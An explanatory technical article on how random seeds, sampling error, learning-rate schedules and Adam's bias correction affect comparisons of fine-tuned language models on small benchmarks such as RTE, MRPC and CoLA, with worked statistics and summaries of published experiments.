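# Comparing Fine-Tuned Models on Small Datasets: Random Seeds, Early Stopping and Train-to-Test Gaps

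## What is being compared when two fine-tuned models are compared?

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained neural network on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known answers. Pretraining does this on a large general collection, usually of text. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, so it can work with a few thousand examples or even a few hundred. Researchers compare fine-tuned models to decide which pretrained model, training method or setting to prefer. On small datasets the comparison is delicate, because two runs of exactly the same method can end with different scores. (A run is one complete training of a model from the same starting point with one set of random choices.)

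Much of the controlled evidence concerns BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in the late 2010s. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned its larger version, which has about 340 million weights, hundreds of times on each of four tasks. Their set-up is typical of the period. BERT is not pretrained to answer the yes-or-no questions in these tasks, so they added an output layer with 2,048 weights, about 0.0006% of the total. These weights start at random values, and fine-tuning changes them together with the pretrained weights.

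### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

At each training step, the model processes a small group of examples, called a batch. The training program compares the outputs with the right answers and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate is the multiplier that sets how far the weights move. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an epoch takes 20 steps with 1,000 examples and batches of 50. Dodge and colleagues used batches of 16, a learning rate of 0.00002 and three epochs, which is only about 470 steps on their smallest dataset of about 2,500 training examples.

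Hugging Face's *Trainer* documents a widely used fine-tuning program that, by default, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model at one moment in training) every 500 steps, does not score the model on held-out data during training, and does not return to the best checkpoint at the end. With these settings, the user gets the weights from the last step, and a run of 470 steps ends before the first scheduled save. The stopping point and the learning-rate schedule (how the learning rate changes during training) both affect the final score, so they are as much a part of the method being compared as the architecture is.

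### Three sets of examples

Researchers divide their labelled examples into three parts. They use the training set to update the model's weights and the validation set, which many papers call the development set, to choose the learning rate, checkpoint and run. The test set is for the final score and should influence nothing before that. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, describe the usual routine as tuning on the first two sets and then scoring the model that did best on validation on unseen data. The separation matters because a run picked for its high validation score was probably a little lucky on those examples, so its score there is too high. Dodge and colleagues report validation scores throughout, so their best results may be too high for the same reason.

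An ordinary test set is in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same source, by the same process, as the training examples. If a model is fine-tuned to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, other sentences from the same collection of reviews are in-distribution. Complaints to a phone company are out-of-distribution because their vocabulary, length and ways of expressing criticism are different, even though the task is the same. A score on the film reviews is therefore evidence of how well the model classifies film reviews, and may not reflect how well it classifies complaints.

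### The scores

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In an example from Google's glossary, a tumour classifier correctly identifies 18 of 19 tumours and raises 6 false alarms among 458 healthy cases. Its accuracy is 470 out of 477, or 98.5%, but always answering "no tumour" would give 96.0%.

The F1 score avoids this by leaving out the healthy cases that the classifier got right. With *TP* for tumours found, *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for tumours missed,

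$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{36}{36 + 6 + 1} \approx 0.84,$$

and the program that never reports a tumour gets 0. F1 depends on which class counts as the target, though. Computed for "no tumour" instead, it is 0.99 for the same predictions. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts, including the true negatives *TN*, and does not change when the classes swap places:

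$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} \approx 0.84.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing.

All of these scores appear in *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine English sentence-understanding tasks. The four that Dodge and colleagues chose recur throughout the literature on fine-tuning randomness:

| Task | Question | Training examples | Validation examples | Score | Result of always guessing the commonest label |
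|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does the first sentence imply the second? | 2,500 | 277 | accuracy | 0.53 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean nearly the same? | 3,700 | 409 | average of accuracy and F1 | 0.75 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 1,043 | MCC | 0.00 |
| SST | Is the sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | 873 | accuracy | 0.51 |

The last column gives the score of a failed run, one that ends no better than always guessing the same label. Even a model that scores 0.75 on MRPC may have learned nothing. These small tasks remain in use. For example, *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) evaluates on RTE, MRPC and CoLA along with two larger GLUE tasks.

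### Sampling error

Even with a single finished model and no further training, the score is uncertain, because the test set is a finite sample. Let *p* be the share of examples the model would get right if the supply were unlimited. Each test example then behaves like the toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability *p*. One toss has variance *p*(1 − *p*), the average of *n* independent tosses has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root:

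$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 70% accuracy on the 277 validation examples of RTE, the standard error is √(0.21/277) ≈ 0.0275, or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about ±5.4 points, so the data are compatible with a true accuracy from roughly 65% to 75%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many examples. The formula assumes that the examples are independent and that the model was not selected for its score on them. It applies only to accuracy. For F1 or MCC, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on thousands of random resamples of the test set.

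Dodge and colleagues quote RTE validation accuracies of 83.8% for XLNet and 86.6% for RoBERTa, two successors of BERT. The 2.8-point difference is about eight sentence pairs, and the 95% interval around XLNet's figure alone is ±4.3 points.

Comparing the two models' confidence intervals is crude because both models answer the same examples and will often get the same hard ones wrong. McNemar's test uses only the examples that exactly one of the two models gets wrong. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) examines it alongside four alternatives. If only the first model misses *a* examples and only the second misses *b*, the statistic is (|*a* − *b*| − 1)²/(*a* + *b*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on RTE's 277 examples one model alone misses 30 and the other alone misses 18. The second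 model's accuracy is 4.3 points higher, but the statistic is only 2.5, so the difference is not significant at that level.

### What the seed controls

Training also adds randomness. A program's random numbers come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a given starting number, called the seed. In fine-tuning, that sequence normally determines three things.

The random seed affects, among other things, the starting weights of any new parts of the model. Dodge and colleagues drew the output layer's weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Much current fine-tuning of large language models freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small added component called an adapter. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, the change to a weight matrix is the product *BA* of two much smaller matrices. By default, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA*, *A* starts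 at random values and *B* at zero, so the adapter initially leaves the pretrained model's behaviour unchanged whatever the seed. The seed has an effect from the first training step, because the update to *B* depends on the random values in *A*.

The seed also fixes the data order, which is how the program shuffles the training examples into batches, and determines which of the network's internal signals are switched off at each training step. Switching off a random fraction of these signals is called dropout, and Dodge and colleagues used a fraction of 10% in their experiments.

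A single seed does not always control weight initialization, dropout and data order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, the seed controlled only the first two, so all three runs in each group used the same data order. The paper calls the resulting standard deviation a lower bound on the full variability. This is true on average over possible data orders, but not necessarily for the one order used, and three runs give only a rough estimate of any spread. It is easy to fix the data order by mistake when using the Trainer, which takes the order from its own seed, 42 by default, unless a separate data seed is set. A script that passes its seed only to PyTorch, the underlying software framework, can therefore leave the order unchanged between runs.

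Two fine-tuning runs with the same seed can still start from different weights. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Fixing the random seed in the Trainer does not produce the same...*, a user fine-tuned a small BERT-type model on CoLA twice with seed 123 and got correlations of 0.494 and 0.497. The script had created the model, including its random output layer, before the Trainer set the seed. Setting the seed before creating the model, or letting the Trainer create the model, fixes this.

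### Why a fixed seed does not guarantee the same result

Even with every seed fixed, two runs on a graphics processor (GPU) can diverge. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism* lists the varying order in which threads add numbers as a frequent cause of differing outputs. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference in the last digit can grow.

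PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across software releases or platforms, or between a GPU and a CPU, even with identical seeds. It also lists four ways PyTorch can compute attention, the central operation in language models. The plain one can be fully deterministic. The three faster ones are deterministic in the forward pass, which produces the outputs, but by default not in the backward pass, which works out the weight changes. Fine-tuning needs both passes. Users can force many operations to be deterministic, which usually makes them slower, but an option that only warns about non-deterministic attention does not turn it off. Hugging Face recommends its own full-determinism setting only for debugging.

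Training runs that share a seed are not guaranteed to match, but they can. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Giles Thomas trained a language model of 163 million weights twice, on different machines more than a month apart, fixing only the seeds, and the two sets of weights matched bit for bit. When he fine-tuned a Qwen model as a classifier, he needed three further determinism settings to get reproducible runs. He also points out that a change to the architecture can alter how many random numbers the program draws before training begins. Two methods given the same seed can therefore still train with different random numbers.

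### Three claims

"A beats B" can be a statement about two trained models, about two methods, or about the best run that each method produced.

A claim about two trained models concerns two particular sets of weights. Dietterich gives the example of a company that sells an instrument with a built-in blood-cell classifier. The company needs to know which finished classifier is more accurate, whether or not its training was lucky. A large enough test set and a paired test such as McNemar's will show this without any further training.

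Most research papers are meant to support claims about methods. Dietterich gives the example of an e-mail program that retrains its junk filter on each user's mail, so the seller must choose the procedure that usually gives the better filter. Reimers and Gurevych offer two definitions of a superior method: A is superior to B if its expected test score is higher, or if a model from A scores at least as well as a model from B with probability above one half. Both definitions concern distributions of scores, and one run of each method gives only one sample from each distribution. Dietterich accepts McNemar's test for this purpose only where the variation from the choice of training set and from the algorithm's own randomness is small. Fine-tuning is unlikely to meet this condition. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) still reports significant seed-to-seed variability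 for pretrained language models on GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE.

A claim about best runs compares the run with the highest validation score from each method. This has some appeal because nobody deploys a failed run. But the best of fifty runs will tend to beat the best of five from the same method, so the claim is unclear unless the number of runs is reported. The selected runs' test scores also depend partly on chance.

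Reimers and Gurevych measured how often a difference between two trained models is mistaken for a difference between the methods that produced them. They trained an older type of network, used for tasks such as marking names in news text, 100,000 times on each of seven datasets, changing only the random numbers. They then labelled half the runs as method A and half as method B. Because the two methods were identical, a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. When they compared single runs, the bootstrap test found one in 11% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset. Picking the best of 50 runs on each side by validation score barely helped, lowering the range to 9% to 29%. The test was working properly, because the two trained models often did differ in quality, but it was a mistake to attribute that difference to the method. When they compared the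 scores of 25 runs against those of 25 others, false alarms fell to about 5% on every dataset. All the runs used the same division into training, validation and test examples, so the result covers variation from the seed but doesn't show whether a different sample of training data would have changed the ranking.

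## How much does a score change when only the seed changes?

Seed-to-seed variability is the spread of scores across runs that differ only in the seed. Published measurements of it range from about 0.05 to about 18 percentage points. It depends on the amount of training data, the task, the learning rate and the number of weights that fine-tuning changes.

A method can be stable in two senses. One is that its accuracy hardly changes from run to run. Researchers usually measure this with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical run's accuracy is from the average. The other is that different runs give the same answer to the same question. A method can be stable in the first sense but not the second. Suppose two runs each answer six of ten yes-or-no questions correctly. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but they may share only two correct answers, in which case they disagree on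 the other eight questions.

### Two name taggers, rerun in 2017

In 2016, Ma and Hovy published a program that marks the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Its F1 score was 91.21%, and they concluded it was significantly better than a program by Lample and colleagues, which scored 90.94%. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran both programs many times, changing only the seed.

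| Program | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The ranking reversed in the reruns, where the program by Lample and colleagues had the higher median and the smaller spread. None of the other program's 86 reruns reached its published score. But the two ranges overlap almost completely, so a single run of each could easily have put either program ahead.

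The same researchers also trained 1,830 network configurations twice each, with a new seed the second time. The median gap between the two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 points across tasks. The largest gap was 8.23 points, between F1 scores of 82.5% and 74.3%, on a task of marking every word that refers to a person, place or organisation.

In experiments on small datasets, fine-tuned BERT models varied much more between seeds than these networks did, even though nearly all of the starting weights in fine-tuning are the same in every run. These networks started from random weights, apart from pretrained word representations.

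### BERT on small and large tasks

Dodge and colleagues gave separate seeds to the starting weights of the output layer and to the data order. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA they ran every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data orders, or 625 runs per task. On the much larger SST they ran 15 by 15, or 225. This design makes it possible to hold one source of randomness fixed and see how much variation the other produces. The standard deviations of the validation scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, were:

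| Runs compared | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |
| Same initialisation, different data orders | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Same data order, different initialisations | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |

On RTE the spread across seeds is 6.9 points, more than twice the 2.8-point difference between XLNet and RoBERTa on the same task. On SST it is 0.28 points, about 25 times smaller. SST has 27 times as many training examples as RTE, and because every run lasted three epochs, it also had 27 times as many training steps. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

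Some runs on the three small tasks failed. On MRPC and RTE, the scores form two clusters, one of successful runs and one of failed runs, so few runs score near the mean. The large standard deviations on these two tasks mostly reflect how far apart the clusters are and how many runs fall into each.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that initialisation and data order contribute about equally, but on RTE neither accounts for half of the variation by itself. If the two effects simply added up, fixing one would remove about half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the standard deviation would fall from 0.069 to about 0.049. It fell only to 0.066 or 0.067. Most of the variation therefore comes from particular combinations of the two, where an initialisation that fails with one data order succeeds with another, or from randomness that neither seed controlled.

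Newer experiments show the same pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes training a language model with 300 million weights from scratch five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of its final loss (the error that training minimises) was 0.0082 when both the initialisation and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initialisation changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Hardware randomness alone can have a similar effect. In *AQLoRA* (2026), which tests a method for fine-tuning compressed models, three runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, against 0.25 for six runs with different seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these results suggest that training amplifies almost any small disturbance until outcomes vary about as much as they would with every source of randomness present.

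Dodge and colleagues also tested whether some seeds are better than others. For each task they compared the initialisations with the best and worst average scores, did the same for the data orders, and found significant differences every time. However, they picked the extremes after seeing the results. After correcting for the 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds (105 pairs on SST), only the initialisations on MRPC and the data orders on SST still differ significantly. One initialisation came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST, which is a stronger hint that some seeds are better, because it is unlikely to be a coincidence. That initialisation would be of little use for an output layer of a different shape.

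### Thirteen tasks, and agreement on single examples

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured both kinds of stability by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. For agreement, they calculated the share of examples on which two runs gave the same answer, for each of the ten pairs of runs per task.

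| Task | Training examples | Mean score | Standard deviation | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 250 | 98.8 | 1.10 | |
| COPA | 400 | 73.2 | 12.83 | 67.6% |
| RTE (GLUE) | 2,490 | 84.0 | 0.47 | 92.8% |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 2,500 | 69.6 | 18.22 | 71.8% |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 90.3 | 0.93 | 92.2% |
| WiC | 5,428 | 68.4 | 2.83 | 79.1% |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 92.2 | 0.30 | |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 64.5 | 0.64 | 94.2% |
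| BoolQ | 9,427 | 85.1 | 0.24 | 94.8% |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 79.0 | 12.21 | 76.2% |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 95.7 | 0.71 | 98.1% |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 94.5 | 0.16 | 96.8% |
| QQP | 363,846 | 92.0 | 0.07 | 96.0% |

STS-B is a regression task, so exact agreement does not apply. The published agreement for CB, 91.6%, is impossible at an accuracy of 98.8%, because two runs that are each wrong on about 1.2% of the examples can disagree on at most about 2.4% of them.

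Zhou and colleagues label the spread "VAR" and call it a variance, but their formula takes the square root, so the figures are standard deviations in points. They tested on the validation sets because the official test sets have no public labels. They also chose settings for each task that reproduced published scores on those same examples, so the means are probably a little too high.

SuperGLUE's RTE has the largest spread, and its summary figures suggest that some runs failed. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 47% would give its mean of 69% and standard deviation of 18. On a yes-or-no task, 47% is no better than guessing. Other splits fit less well. With four good runs and one bad one, for example, the bad run would have to score about 33%, far below chance. MultiRC looks similar, since four runs at 85% and one at 55% match its accuracy figures. Its recall (the share of positive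 examples that a run finds) had a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 38. Four runs with a recall of 85% and one with a recall of zero would give the same mean, with a standard deviation of 38 if the formula divides by four or 34 if it divides by five. These run scores are inferred from summary figures, but failed runs explain those figures better than ordinary scatter does.

The agreement column shows that runs with almost identical scores can still give different answers. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy across the five runs has a standard deviation of only 0.07 points. But any two runs disagree on 4% of the 40,430 validation examples, or about 1,600 question pairs.

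The two measures are connected. When two runs disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the runs are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a coin, and the wins on either side mostly cancel. With agreement *A* on *n* examples, the gap between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √((1 − *A*)/*n*), and a single run's score has a standard deviation of

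$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-A}{2n}}.$$

The formula gives 0.07 points for QQP, which matches the observed spread, and 0.17 for QNLI, where the observed spread is 0.16. On these two large tasks, the runs appear to be equally good and to differ only in which hard examples they happen to get right. For SuperGLUE's RTE, which has 500 validation examples, the formula gives 1.7 points but the observed spread is 18.2, so the runs differ in quality.

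Some agreement also comes from chance, since two runs that guessed at random on a balanced yes-or-no task would agree half the time. *PolyPythias* (2025), a comparison of language models pretrained with different seeds, corrects for this with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*A* − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ), where *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On a balanced yes-or-no task, 72% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44.

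When comparing two methods, the relevant measure of stability is the spread of the overall score. Zhou and colleagues point to medical diagnosis as a case where the stability of single predictions matters more, since a stable average doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis depends on the seed.

### Large language models

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several large models to reason in Greek, including a version of Qwen3.6 with about 36 billion weights. After spending weeks trying to raise that model's score with better data and different training recipes, they retrained one configuration with three seeds and changed nothing else. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions.

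The 7.7-point range was larger than the largest effect the researchers had measured, which was 6.3 points, and they withdrew five conclusions. One difference between recipes held up, but only when they averaged over 15 separately trained models.

The low score came mainly from logic, which is averaged with mathematics and commonsense to give the overall score. The logic score fell from about 55 to 35.6. Logic questions have three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and the logic score is the average recall over the three. In one case, changing the seed cut the recall for "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had switched to answering "unknown". A drop of that size takes about 22 points off the logic score and about 7.5 off the overall average. The requested answer line was missing from 10% and 3% of responses in the two good runs, and from 41% in the bad one. Other measurements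 barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words.

Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for it from 2.3 to 27.7. Their training set was also large, with 59,107 reasoning examples, about 24 times the size of RTE, so the 7.7 points don't indicate what to expect with 2,000 examples. The experiment does show that a large model trained on tens of thousands of examples can still occasionally have a bad run, and that the spread depends partly on how the benchmark turns answers into a score.

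Other recent measurements vary widely. At the low end, *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.14 points over three LoRA runs on a language task and an image task. *AQLoRA* reports 0.11 and 0.19 points for the two methods it compares on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

At the high end, *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports results for RoBERTa fine-tuned with ten seeds to predict whether a text is persuasive. On one dataset, the mean accuracy was 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. One run found 6% of the positive examples and another found 90%. The precision and recall figures imply that about a third of the examples were positive, so always answering "no" would score about 67%. These runs had learned little, and the seed mostly determined how often the model answered "yes". Noisy labels can also make results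 depend heavily on the seed. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), after 40% of the training labels were flipped, the seed could determine whether a Llama-2 model learned the task or collapsed.

Scores can also vary widely between seeds on a property that the training data do not target. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and measured how many of 440 harmful requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap may come from random choices during text generation. Every set-up became more harmful on average after fine-tuning, but the size of the increase varied with the seed.

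### Is small data the cause?

The BERT results suggest that small datasets cause large spreads, but when Zhou and colleagues tested this across 13 tasks, they found a correlation of −0.25 between training size and standard deviation, which they describe as weak.

The correlation of −0.25 between task size and spread probably understates the relationship. An ordinary correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and a few extreme values can dominate it. Here QQP is far larger than every other task, and three tasks have far larger spreads than the rest. Correlating the tasks' ranks by size and spread gives −0.60. Neither number is precise with only 13 tasks, so the −0.25 is compatible with anything from about −0.70 to +0.35. The smallest tasks also have the smallest validation sets. COPA has 100 validation examples, so one changed answer moves the score by a full point.

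Still, dataset size can't be the whole explanation. RTE appears in both GLUE and SuperGLUE with almost the same number of training examples, but the standard deviation was 0.47 points in the GLUE version and 18.2 in the SuperGLUE version. The most obvious difference in the settings is the learning rate, which was twice as high for SuperGLUE. MultiRC had 27,243 training examples and a spread of 12.2 points, while BoolQ had a third as many examples and a spread of 0.24.

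*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts an 8-billion-weight vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial or industrial photographs. Each task has only ten labelled training images. The main method trains a soft prompt, a few vectors added to the model's input, and leaves the model's own weights frozen. With three seeds on each of eight tasks, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score, a ratio known as the coefficient of variation. On pictures of lacrosse matches, the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 out of 100. Re-evaluating the same trained prompt changed the scores very little, so the variation came from training.

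LoRA was much more stable on the same ten images. The ratio between the two standard deviations averaged 7.9, but one task with a ratio of 37 raises that average, and the median is about 3.6. LoRA's coefficient of variation averaged about 9%, so having only ten images per task does not by itself explain a spread of 28%.

The paper attributes the difference to how few weights the soft prompt trains, a few thousand compared with LoRA's 175 million. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) offers some support. It fine-tunes a 60-million-weight model to translate questions into database queries, with three seeds per method. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for full fine-tuning and 6.3 for the smallest LoRA adapter. But the soft prompt in the vision-language experiment also had a learning rate 100 times higher than LoRA's.

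Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, show that the learning rate can affect how much scores vary between seeds. They trained a 400-million-weight model to recognise unsafe prompts, using 29,095 examples and 15 seeds per method. With learning rates fixed in advance, LoRA had a standard deviation of 1.99 points on the test set, against 0.39 for full fine-tuning, and its average score was 2.1 points lower. When they instead chose both learning rates with the same search on validation data, LoRA's best rate was a quarter of the original. At that rate, with the same number of examples and trained weights, its standard deviation fell to 0.65 points and its average score matched full fine-tuning's.

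## Why do some runs fail, and how does the learning-rate schedule affect this?

A learning rate that is too high can widen the spread between seeds, as it did for Alderete and colleagues, and can also stop a run from learning anything. In failed BERT runs, the effective learning rate was often several times the stated one during the first few dozen steps, and small datasets left few steps to recover. Failed runs with LoRA adapters also cluster at the highest learning rates.

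### Warm-up, decay and the number of steps

Most fine-tuning schedules start with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to its peak. This keeps the early updates small while any new output layer is still random. The rate then falls so that the weights can settle. With *T* steps in total, *T*ᵥᵥ of them for warm-up, and a peak rate η, the rate at step *t* is

$$\eta\,\frac{t}{T_w}\ \text{(warm-up)},\qquad \eta\,\frac{T-t}{T-T_w}\ \text{(linear decay)},\qquad \frac{\eta}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)\ \text{(cosine decay)}.$$

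*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a slightly more general version, in which the learning rate decays to a chosen fraction of its peak. When the rate decays to zero, both linear and cosine decay reach half the peak at the midpoint. A quarter of the way through, the cosine rate is at 85% of the peak and the linear rate is at 75%. Three quarters of the way through, the cosine rate is at 15% and the linear rate is at 25%.

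A plateau schedule has no fixed end. The program holds the rate constant until the validation score has gone a set number of evaluations without improving, then cuts the rate, often to a half or a tenth. On a small validation set the score can stall by chance, so the timing of the cut can differ between seeds. The schedule also lets the validation examples influence the weights, which makes the validation score a less neutral estimate. *A Better Start*, by Chen, Wen and colleagues, describes a variant that uses the training loss instead and starts the decay once the loss has nearly stopped changing for several steps in a row.

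Linear and cosine schedules need the total number of steps in advance, and researchers usually set it in epochs. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, started from the settings that BERT's creators recommended. These have the same batch size, peak learning rate and number of epochs (three) as the runs by Dodge and colleagues, with warm-up over the first 10% of steps and linear decay. With these settings, a run on RTE has 468 steps, 47 of them warm-up, and a run on the much larger QNLI has about 19,600.

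### Adam's first steps

Nearly all of these experiments use Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's update to that weight's recent gradients. (A gradient measures how the error changes when the weight changes.) Adam keeps a running average of the gradient *g* and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

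The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so *m* reflects roughly the last ten gradients and *v* roughly the last thousand. The weight moves by the learning rate times *m*/(√*v* + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too small. If every gradient equals *g*, then *m* at step *t* is (1 − β₁ᵗ)*g* and *v* is (1 − β₂ᵗ)*g*². Adam's bias correction divides each average by its shortfall. Apart from the effect of ε, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by

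$$\rho(t)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$

With the correction, steady gradients produce an update of exactly the nominal size. BERT's original code left the correction out, and as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, point out, much of the research on fine-tuning copied it. Because *v* takes longer than *m* to build up and sits in the denominator, the uncorrected updates are too large, by a factor of 1/ρ:

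| Step | 1 − 0.9ᵗ | √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) | Update as a multiple of the nominal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.100 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 3.2 |
| 468 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 1.6 |

Without Adam's bias correction, updates are too large early in training, peaking at about 6.6 times the corrected size near step 12. They are still 60% too large at step 468, when a three-epoch run on RTE ends. These ratios hold for any gradients. If the gradients are steady, the corrected update also equals the nominal learning rate.

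Warm-up hides part of the problem. At step 10 on RTE, the scheduled rate is only 21% of its peak, so the update is about 1.4 times the nominal peak. But warm-up ends at step 47, when the excess is still 4.6-fold, and the model then trains as if the learning rate were about 0.00009. Larger datasets have longer warm-ups, so the excess has mostly gone by the time the rate peaks:

| Task | Training examples | Steps in three epochs | Warm-up steps | Largest uncorrected update, as a multiple of the nominal peak |
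|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any task cut to 1,000 examples | 1,000 | 189 | 19 | 6.3 |
| RTE | 2,491 | 468 | 47 | 4.6 |
| MRPC | 3,669 | 690 | 69 | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 1,605 | 160 | 2.6 |
| SST | 67,349 | 12,630 | 1,263 | 1.2 |
| QNLI | 104,744 | 19,641 | 1,964 | 1.1 |

This probably partly explains why Dodge and colleagues, who used the uncorrected version, measured a spread on SST 25 times smaller than on RTE. Zhang and colleagues found that the correction made no difference on the full MNLI dataset, which is even larger than SST.

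β₂ also affects how far the uncorrected update exceeds its nominal size. Mosbach and colleagues trained RoBERTa with the model's own β₂ setting of 0.98, which limits the uncorrected update to about 1.6 times the nominal size. They found that RoBERTa was more stable than BERT without bias correction and gained less from adding it.

*Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025) treats Adam's bias correction as a hidden learning-rate schedule and recommends dropping it. When they pretrained a language model of 160 million weights with warm-up and cosine decay, the best result was the same with and without the correction. At the usual β values, though, results were more sensitive to the learning rate without it. When both β values are 0.95, the correction makes the first update about 4.5 times larger rather than smaller. Their experiments cover pretraining and image classification, where runs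 are long and an explicit warm-up can serve the same purpose, so they do not contradict the BERT results, which come from runs of a few hundred steps.

### Inside a failed run

Mosbach and colleagues compared BERT runs that failed on RTE with runs that succeeded. In ten failed runs, the training loss stayed near 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a probability of one half. These models did not fit their own training examples, so overfitting cannot explain the failures. Zhang and colleagues also found that leaving out Adam's bias correction raised the average training loss.

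The gradients also differed between failed and successful runs. Training computes them backwards, from the output layer down through BERT's 24 layers. In a failed run, only the top layers had sizeable gradients, and those in the bottom layers almost vanished. In a successful run, the gradients were also small at first, but they started to grow after about 70 steps and ended nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run. Adam normally compensates for small gradients by dividing by their typical size, but it also adds a constant, ε, to the divisor. In these experiments ε was 0.000001, and weights with gradients far below ε barely move. This may be why the lower layers stopped learning.

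The gradient plots show one failed and one successful BERT run, but RoBERTa and ALBERT, another successor of BERT, behaved the same way. The researchers also mapped the training loss on a plane through the pretrained, failed and successful weights. The failed run ended in a high-loss valley, separated by a ridge from the valley that the successful run reached. Oversized early updates could plausibly push a model into the wrong valley, and small later updates would have difficulty moving it out.

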